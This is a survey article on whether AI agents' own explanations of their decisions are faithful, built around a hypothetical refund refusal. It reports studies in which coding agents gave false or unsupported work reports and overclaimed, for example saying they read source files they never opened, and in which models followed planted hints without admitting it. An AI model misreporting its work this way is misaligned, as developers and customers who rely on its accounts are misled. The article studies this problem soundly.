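# Explaining AI agents' decisions from recorded state or from the agent's own words

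## What it takes to explain an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It reads observations, such as a customer's message or the contents of a file, and calls tools that change something, such as a payment system or a code repository. Businesses now give agents work that somebody may later want explained. For example, a customer may ask why a shop turned down a refund, or a developer may ask why an agent rewrote one file but not another. The easiest way to find out is to ask the agent, which will answer fluently. Researchers disagree about whether such an answer reports what produced the choice or only offers reasons that fit it, and about what to use instead.

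### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run on some version of the same cycle. Software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. When the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without requesting another call.

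A model often writes out some reasoning before it calls a tool. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern of alternating thoughts and actions. In its notation, an agent at step t has a context cₜ, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and acts on a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in that context. A thought counts as an action, but it changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. The next context, cₜ₊₁, is just cₜ with the thought added, and the next action depends on this longer text.

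A tool call acts on the world outside the agent. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the orders sit in a database that the agent can read or alter only through its tools. Each call a takes the database from a state s to a state s′ and returns an observation o, or (s, a) ↦ (s′, o). When the agent registers a return, for example, the order's status changes to "return requested". Because errors and choices build up over many such steps, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that explaining an agent means explaining its whole trajectory of states, actions and observations. For older systems, it was enough to explain a single output for a single input.

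A decision is a point in the loop where the model produced one action although its policy left others open. A refusal counts even though it involves no tool call, because the agent could have issued the refund but wrote a message instead. The refusal doesn't change the database, so only the conversation log shows that the agent made a decision.

### A refusal on day 34

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shop's refund agent for a refund 34 days after delivery, but the shop's policy allows refunds for only 30 days. The agent refuses and explains that the request falls "outside the window". The agent's context also contains a note calling the customer abusive.

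The refusal looks correct. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the test just described, instructs the agent to deny any request that goes against the policy, so a well-behaved agent would refuse. The stated reason is also true, since 34 is more than 30. But the delivery date and the note were both in the context, and the agent's policy π depends on the whole context. The agent may have refused because of the date, in which case it would have refused a courteous customer too. It may have refused because of the note, in which case it would also have refused on day 12, but on some other ground. Or the date and the note might each have been enough. The customer would read the same three words in all three cases.

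### Three accounts an agent gives of itself

Those three words could appear at different moments, and the timing matters because the model has different text in its context each time.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. It is part of the context when the model picks its action, so it can affect that action. Users do not always see all of it. In Bolin's sample log, for example, a reasoning entry consists of a short readable summary and an encrypted block. Chaduvula and colleagues regard such text as necessary but insufficient for explaining agents, because it is the model's own report and can differ from the actual causes, especially when tool results or memory updates have the most influence on the next step. They recommend comparing it with the log to find where the model's account differs from what it did.

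An explanation given on request comes after the action and cannot have contributed to it. The software adds the question to the conversation, and the model generates a reply from the text it now has, as in any other pass through the agent's loop. That text may differ from what the model had when it acted. Codex, for example, replaces a conversation with a shorter version once the conversation passes a set length, so an agent asked on Friday about a refusal on Monday may have only the shorter version to work from.

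The work report is the summary an agent writes at the end of a task, mostly about what it did and found. Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that developers who delegate long tasks rarely follow each step, so the report becomes their main account of the work. Other agents that resume the job rely on such records too. In one case, an agent added some calls to a program and reported that these ensured the database tables would exist. When the user restarted the server, the same missing-table errors appeared, because the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The researchers checked 435 reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. An agent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reported reading the full source code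 of a service, although it had never opened 59 of the 100 files.

All of these are self-explanations in so far as they give the model's reasons for a choice.

### What happened, what supports it, what caused it

"Why did the agent refuse?" runs together several questions, and different evidence answers each.

Part of explaining an agent's decision is establishing what happened: which records the agent looked up, what came back, which tools it called and what it wrote to the customer. A complete log records most of this. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, as the unopened files show.

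An explanation also has to identify the evidence that supports the choice, meaning the facts that make the stated reason true or well founded. For the refund, these are the delivery date, the request date and the 30-day limit. They may be hard to find in a standard customer-service agent. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents keep tool outputs, earlier messages and policy text in one growing prompt, from which the model has to reconstruct the situation each time it acts. The model may fetch the right record and later act on a stale or garbled version of it. LedgerAgent instead copies the result of every successful lookup into a typed dictionary, where a fixed address such as orders.1234 leads to that order's stored values. This is an example of structured state, which is explicit, typed data about the objects a task concerns (orders, files, permissions)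 and their values at a given time. If the two dates and the limit are recorded this way, anyone can confirm "outside the window" without consulting the agent.

The dates and the rule support the refusal, but they don't show what caused it. Evidence influences a decision, as distinct from supporting it, when it changes what the agent does. Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The obesity argument is just as strong in that case, but it doesn't explain why she acted. The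 note in the refund case is comparable to the husband's company. A language model may not have motives at all, but the question of influence is only whether the output would have been different without the note.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found the same gap in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally affected it. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that confirms it. It may have drawn the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, so checking the citation against the document can't distinguish them. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the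 fact in this way.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

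Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Readers need the explanation because they don't already understand the model, so they have nothing to compare it with. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlighted words played no part in any of the predictions.

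Some researchers use "faithful" more loosely. Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful when the logs do not support its claims, and some work on retrieval uses "answer faithfulness" to mean that the retrieved text supports the answer. These uses concern accuracy or evidence, whereas faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns the process that produced the output. A work report could correctly describe everything the agent did and still misstate why it did it.

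Nobody can directly observe the process behind a model's decision, so researchers usually test whether an explanation matches it by changing the input and watching the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it has to choose whether Jordan's motive was being helpful or taking credit. Suppose it chooses being helpful, but switches to taking credit when the experimenter changes the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The inserted word is the only controlled difference, so the switch can be attributed to it, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. Formally, influence is 1 if the inserted factor changes the decision and 0 if it does not, mention is 1 if the explanation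 cites the factor and 0 if it does not, and a faithful explanation has the two equal. An explanation therefore fails if it omits a factor that had influence or cites one that had none. Without the second condition, a model could pass by listing everything in its context.

A yes-or-no measure is too coarse for many choices, because a language model samples its output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore define a factor's effect as a shift in the whole distribution of answers. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the alternative values that the factor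 could take. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, a model since superseded, 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and explained its choices by the candidates' age, skills and traits. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations in either round mentioned gender.

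On this approach, a driver is a factor that would have changed the choice or its probability if it had been different. A faithful explanation names the drivers. This definition is awkward when, for example, the date and the note would each have guaranteed the refusal. Changing only one of them would then change nothing, so testing one factor at a time would find no driver.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, treats it as alignment between the features that drive a decision and those the explanation emphasises, which can be partial. Suppose the refund agent refuses almost no requests inside the window, 90% of late requests without a note, and 99% of late requests with one. Then "outside the window" names the main driver and leaves out a minor one, the note. We can't tell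 from the policy or the agent's answer whether anything like this holds for the actual refusal, but rerunning the decision without the note might show it.

There are three main views on how to treat an agent's own answer in such a case. The first is that self-explanations are rationalisations, meaning convincing text that fits a choice other factors may have produced. The second, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends, is that self-explanations carry information that helps to predict what a model will do, and that developers can improve them. The third is that an explanation should be based on recorded evidence and the states of the objects involved, whatever the agent says about itself.

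## The view that a model's account of itself is rationalisation

Some researchers treat a model's explanation of its own choice as a rationalisation because the model writes it the same way it writes any other text, and they see nothing in that process that would tie the explanation to whatever produced the choice. An explanation may still be accurate, but on this view a reader has no good reason to expect it to be. Researchers can hold this view without thinking that models lie, or even that their explanations are usually wrong.

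### How a model comes to write an explanation

Sarkar (2024) states the first step of the argument most plainly, in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model produces the explanation by running again. A real explanation would draw on the training data, the parameters, or the activations (the internal values the model computed) that went into producing the output. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, accurately or otherwise. Requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt changes little, because although each may influence the other, the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer.

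Attention layers, a standard part of these models, carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. If the original text is still in the context, the run that writes E can therefore draw on internal values computed while the model was processing O, as well as on the words of O. Since the architecture does not rule out access, the argument also needs the premise that training does not favour using whatever access the model has.

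The premise has some support, since models learn to explain from human writing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes learning to do a task from learning to explain it. A model learns to do the task because training adjusts its weights until the answers come out right, and it learns to explain the task by simulating the explanations in its training data. A refund agent's training data presumably includes many people's explanations of why they turned down a refund, none of which describe the inside of a language model.

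Later training rewards text that readers like. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and that models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Both tendencies make explanations more convincing, including explanations of wrong answers. If raters prefer "outside the window" to "a note in your file calls you abusive", training will favour the first answer whatever caused the refusal.

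Neither kind of training compares the explanation with the computation. To reward faithful explanations, a developer would first have to find out what had driven each choice, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt to train models towards faithful reasoning by penalising inconsistencies. The training only partly worked, and on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that had not caused the answer.

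Herrewijnen and colleagues are less critical than Sarkar, calling self-explanations "questionably faithful" for three reasons. They share Sarkar's doubt about access. They also argue that a faithful explanation requires the decision and the explanation to be separate, whereas asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. Lastly, they argue that flattery, bias and hallucination (confident invention) lead models to produce coherent but misleading reasons. For instance, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that when models judged pairs of summaries, irrelevant labels on the summaries affected both the verdicts and the reasons given for them.

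### What people can report about their own choices

The training data would be a better teacher if people explained their own choices accurately. Several well-known experiments suggest that they often don't.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, possibly because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected them when asked directly.

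In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

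People also cited influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing extract from a novel, leaving a description of a messy crib out of some copies. The omission had no detectable effect on how moved the readers were, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. If people who never had an experience give the same account of its effects as people who did, the account probably comes from shared assumptions about what affects what. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying such assumptions, and that even their correct reports are correct only because the assumption happens to fit. Reports should therefore be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

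In the refund case, a missed deadline is a noticeable and highly plausible cause of a refusal. An agent that explained itself as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did would therefore cite the deadline whether or not it had affected the decision.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which influences would have an effect. Their results also concern groups, so nobody can tell which individual shoppers were influenced by the position of the stockings. Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

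Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that an individual's explanation of a choice was false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and counting everything they reported afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. In the remaining trials, participants explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde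 woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real decision had survived. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients after surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of their brains. In Barez and colleagues' summary, the hemisphere that controls language will explain actions the other hemisphere started, even though it has no access to their cause. Gazzaniga called this capacity the interpreter. It resembles Sarkar's description of models as producing fluent explanations that have no connection to the process they describe, but Barez and colleagues call the analogy between the interpreter and models speculative.

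Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that these failures come from asking the wrong questions. In their theory, people can reliably report the information they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Somebody who thinks aloud while solving a problem is mostly putting that information into words. But when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as the effect of a stocking's position, the person has to infer an answer. People are also more likely to infer their answers when they are asked after a delay, or asked general questions like "How did you do these tasks?" With practice, a process often becomes automatic and leaves few intermediate steps to report.

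Both sides can accept the same experiments, and they agree on many of the cases in which reports will be accurate. But Ericsson and Simon give a reason to trust deliberate, stepwise reasoning that people report as they go. By analogy, a chain of thought would deserve more trust than an explanation requested afterwards. Their theory concerns human short-term memory, so this is only an analogy, but the same limitation applies to citing the stockings experiment against language models.

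### A sum with a known mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues tested this more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024 that newer models have long surpassed. They built a substitute for parts of the model from about 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then drew diagrams of which features affected which others as the model answered a particular prompt, and checked the diagrams by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and observing the effect on its output.

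When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer. In this route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route found the exact last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same features active.

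The last-digit feature also turned up in unexpected places, which let the researchers check again that it did what they thought. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal dates from about 1960, so the model could find the year by adding 1959 and 36. When the researchers swapped the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Other models seem to add in unfamiliar ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it.

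In most experiments on self-explanation, researchers can only infer what drove an answer from changes in the answer. Here they had a description of the mechanism that was independent of the model's own words, so they could compare the two directly. The example also avoids the usual complications. The model had not forgotten anything, because the sum and the answer were still in its context, and it had no bias or broken rule to hide. The answer was right, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to reach it, so a reader would have accepted the explanation. That leaves the account Lindsey and colleagues give, that the model learned to add in one way and learned to talk about adding in another.

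This evidence comes from one sum in one model. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The model's reply was also partly right, since the last-digit route does involve knowing what 6 and 9 make, although nothing in the routes the researchers describe corresponds to carrying. A quick sum done without written working is also the kind of automatic process that Ericsson and Simon would not expect a person to report well, so the case tells us little about an agent that reasons through a refund policy line by line.

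In another case from the same study, the model's rationale matched a real cause of its choice. The model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and its rationale was that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found features for pre-eclampsia active inside the model, although the word was not in the prompt. When they suppressed those features, the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

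Defenders of the rationalisation view can explain this match. Any medical textbook would give the same reason for asking about the patient's vision, so the model might have given that reason whatever had happened inside it. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the model's assumption about its own reasoning happened to be correct. We can't tell from a single match whether the model reported its reasoning or repeated the textbook explanation.

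### Parallel computation and sequential text

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can't be an after-the-fact account of a choice the model has already written down, although the model may have settled on an answer internally before it starts. Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought often fail as explanations too. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they leave out no relevant cause. This standard is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, under which a model's accurate report of its own bad reasoning would still be faithful.

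Part of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which models followed a cue planted in the prompt but did not mention it. Another part comes from silent corrections, as when a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer, so something outside those steps must have contributed to the model's answer.

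Barez and colleagues trace the problem to the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer processes information along many routes at once, whereas text has to present one step after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 might, in parallel, recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for finding roots and match the question to similar ones from training. A written derivation would present only one of these routes. Deleting a step from it might not change the answer, because the other routes would still lead to 12. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from smaller models.

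The argument shows that written reasoning leaves things out, but not that it leaves out the main driver. An account that names the main driver and omits the rest is incomplete, which is a much smaller fault than being a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues partly accept this. They don't require the text to match the computation piece by piece, and they allow that on hard problems the written steps may be part of the computation, so faithfulness has to be judged task by task. They advise using chains of thought to communicate, but not treating them as sufficient evidence of how a model works without further checks. They had reason to worry that people do treat them this way, since about 24% of 1,000 recent papers on the technique presented it as making a system interpretable, and in work on autonomous vehicles the share was 17 papers out of 27.

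### Prediction, rationale and explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) ranks three achievements that a model can be credited with when it is used to explain human decisions, such as why people turn down a gamble. The easiest is prediction, which means correctly forecasting what people choose. The next is rationale generation, which means giving a coherent and plausible reason for the choice. The hardest is explanation, which requires evidence that the stated reason tracks what actually produced the decision.

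A model can predict a choice and give a plausible explanation for it without having identified the cause. Suppose a model predicts that somebody will refuse a gamble and attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A system that forecasts the refusal and then attaches a familiar psychological term would do equally well. Wang therefore asks researchers to state exactly what the explanation is supposed to track, rule out such weaker rivals, choose evidence suited to the target and limit the claim to the setting they tested. To support the loss-aversion explanation, they could change the reference point against which people count gains and losses, or use gambles in which loss aversion and general caution lead to different choices.

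Most of this also applies to agents. A narrator that knew the policy and the outcome, and wrote whatever reason connected them, would also explain the refund agent's decision with "outside the window". The phrase therefore gives a rationale for the decision but doesn't show how the agent reached it. The agent's case differs in two ways, however. Researchers can rerun a model with one item changed or intervene on its internals, which they can't do to a person who has already made a decision. A model explaining its own choice might also have information about the process that no outside narrator has. Wang's argument leaves that possibility open because the models it considers only explain decisions they didn't make.

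Wang considers the objection that human reports are also selective and often made up afterwards, so it is unfair to fault models for the same thing. Wang replies that psychologists treat human reports as data that need checking, which is a reason to check models' reports too.

### What would count against the view

The weaker form of this view is that no one should rely on a particular self-explanation without checking it, and hardly any experiment could overturn that. The stronger form, which could turn out to be false, is that self-explanations contain no information about a choice beyond what an informed outsider could guess.

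To refute this view, an agent would have to explain accurately decisions whose real causes nobody would guess, because an outsider could explain ordinary cases correctly too. Suppose a shop replayed hundreds of late refund requests with and without the notes on the customers' files, and found that the notes had made the difference in some refusals but not in others. If the agent cited the note mainly in the first group, and another model with the same transcripts could not tell the groups apart, the agent's explanations would contain information that the other model lacked. Ericsson and Simon apply a similar test to people. Someone who says only that they broke a problem into parts gives little evidence that they remember doing so, but if they describe specific parts that fit the other evidence about how they solved it, their description is hard to explain except as memory.

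Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a single comma can change a model's output, and that a model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. Whether the answer changes in a replay is therefore weak evidence of whether an unmentioned factor affected the original answer.

Researchers could also alter the internal features that led to a decision, without changing any of the conversation's text, and see whether the explanation changed to match. If it did, the model would have to be drawing on its earlier computation, because the text alone could not account for the difference.

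## The view that self-explanations carry information and can be improved

Researchers who defend self-explanations mostly accept the experiments in which models gave false reasons, but they think self-explanations still carry information and can be improved. A model might have information about its own choices that no outside reader has. An explanation that omits one influence may still describe the others correctly. And if models explain themselves badly because nobody trained them to do it well, as proponents of the rationalisation view believe, developers could train them to do it better.

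### What a model can predict about itself

People have privileged access to some facts about themselves, as when a student in class knows she is thinking about her sick grandmother but her classmates can't observe it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for similar access in language models. They counted a fact as introspective only if a model could report it and a second, stronger model with the same training data could not.

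The researchers asked a model about its hypothetical behaviour. One question gave it the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its response would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The researchers got the right answers by running the model separately on the original prompts, and used 30,000 such examples to train it to predict its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same kind of facts about the first. Neither model could reason in writing before answering, and the test questions came from datasets not used in training.

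Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so Llama's advantage in the first comparison was not due to being the better predictor in general. More data would probably not have helped GPT-4o match Llama's accuracy about itself, since GPT-4o hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples.

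Memorised facts can't easily explain two further findings. The training examples gave only the model's most likely answer to each question, yet the trained model's predictions also reflected how likely the alternatives were. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old (35.4% against 21.7%), although none of the new training data described the change.

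Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would say and then identifying the property in question. This would explain why they failed on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit what the result means for explanations. By simulating itself, a refund agent could predict whether it would refuse a request, but to find out why, it would have to simulate the request with and without the abusive-customer note and compare the two. On a task similar to this comparison, Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior. When Binder and colleagues trained both models to predict whether hints or follow-ups like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

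*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different doubt. If two models learned from different data, the resulting differences alone could let each predict its own behavior better than the other model can. To show introspection, a model would have to predict its own behavior better than a closely similar model can.

### When an explanation leaves out a hint

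Much of the evidence against chains of thought comes from planted hints. A researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to A and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models and, as usual, at least 80% of the chains failed. But they argue that the test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning.

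Like Barez and colleagues, people who hold this view accept that written reasoning leaves out most of a model's computation. A chain of thought can omit a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, and still describe accurately how the model weighed the options. The hint test would fail both this chain and one that had nothing to do with the answer. It can also pass a chain that mentions the hint when something else drove the decision.

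Zaman and Srivastava therefore tested the failed chains in two other ways. First, they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the failed chains passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. Second, they adjusted the model's weights to make it "unlearn" a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

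They also measured how a hint reaches the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and reasoning c. Write x′ for the question with the hint added and c′ for the reasoning the model writes when it sees the hint. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it is inserted. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on every dataset, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found similar effects in several settings with two larger models. The reasoning therefore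 carried part of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already chosen.

Suppose a model argues for A because a professor favoured A, and that argument then leads it to answer A. The argument contributed to the answer, but a reader who needs to know about the professor's influence won't find it there. If a faithful explanation has to name the main causes of an answer, leaving out a decisive hint is a failure, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

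Zaman and Srivastava also tried to show that many omissions were due to brevity. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, it hardly rose. They take the contrast as evidence that the models were using the professor hint throughout but only sometimes mentioned it.

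The contrast is weak evidence for this, because the probability rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. A model that mentioned it at random in 13% of its chains would reach 89% at k = 16, while one that almost never mentioned it would stay close to zero. A customer also gets one explanation, not the best of sixteen. In addition, the language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint caught only 31% of real mentions. The results of the ellipsis and unlearning tests still held when the researchers kept only chains containing none of the hint's words.

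The distinction between omission and falsehood still holds. If the refund agent never mentions the note, the omission doesn't show that the date was irrelevant.

### Training models to report what drives their choices

Training methods differ mainly in how developers find the right explanations to train on.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created the right explanations themselves. They invented choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth preferred the condo with the higher total

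w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each a is the condo's score on an attribute and each w is the weight of that attribute. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them any weights. Then, in fresh conversations that contained none of those choices, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

Plunkett and colleagues used a new set of choices to estimate the weights behind the models' decisions. The weights the models reported correlated with these estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters. Correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and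 0.75, not far below the best human results in similar studies, which are about 0.80.

The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these preferences were not random, so an outsider might have guessed many of them.

The random weights count against the view that self-explanations contain only what an informed outsider could guess. But the only outsiders tested were the original models, which had not seen the 5,000 training choices. A careful observer could have worked out the weights from those choices. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected, since learning to choose like Macbeth may just have taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences. They tested only choices between options with listed attributes, which is simpler than most of what an agent does.

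Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, experimented on a model to get correct explanations, then trained a copy of the model to predict the results. They tested what kind of text activates a given internal feature, and how the output changed when they inserted some of the internal values from "Rome is the capital of" while the model was processing "Paris is the capital of". They also tested whether removing a line such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question changed the answer, and to what.

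Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave fully correct answers to only 8.9% of the questions about hints, partly because it rarely predicted that removing a hint would matter. After training, it scored 83.4%, while a Llama model of the same size, trained on the same facts about Qwen, scored 58.1%. On the questions about swapped internal values, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Self-explanation also needed little data. A Llama model that Li and colleagues trained to describe its own features reached 71% to 89% of its eventual scores with only 0.8% of the training features.

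Some of this advantage may come from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains. Llama-3-8B described the features of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model described its own. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but it improved considerably after Li and colleagues aligned its internal representations with those of Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

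### Rewarding an explanation for naming the cause

The models in Li and colleagues' hint experiment answered questions about a factor that the researchers had already named. A customer who asks why the shop refused a refund needs the agent to mention the relevant factor without being asked about it, which is a separate skill. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to say whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But the same models still failed to mention the inserted phrases when they had to explain their decisions.

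Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that are rewarded. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed the decision, or left out one that had not. The phrase had changed the decision in exactly half the examples, so always mentioning it would do no better than never mentioning it. Some insertions were single neutral words, and others were biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

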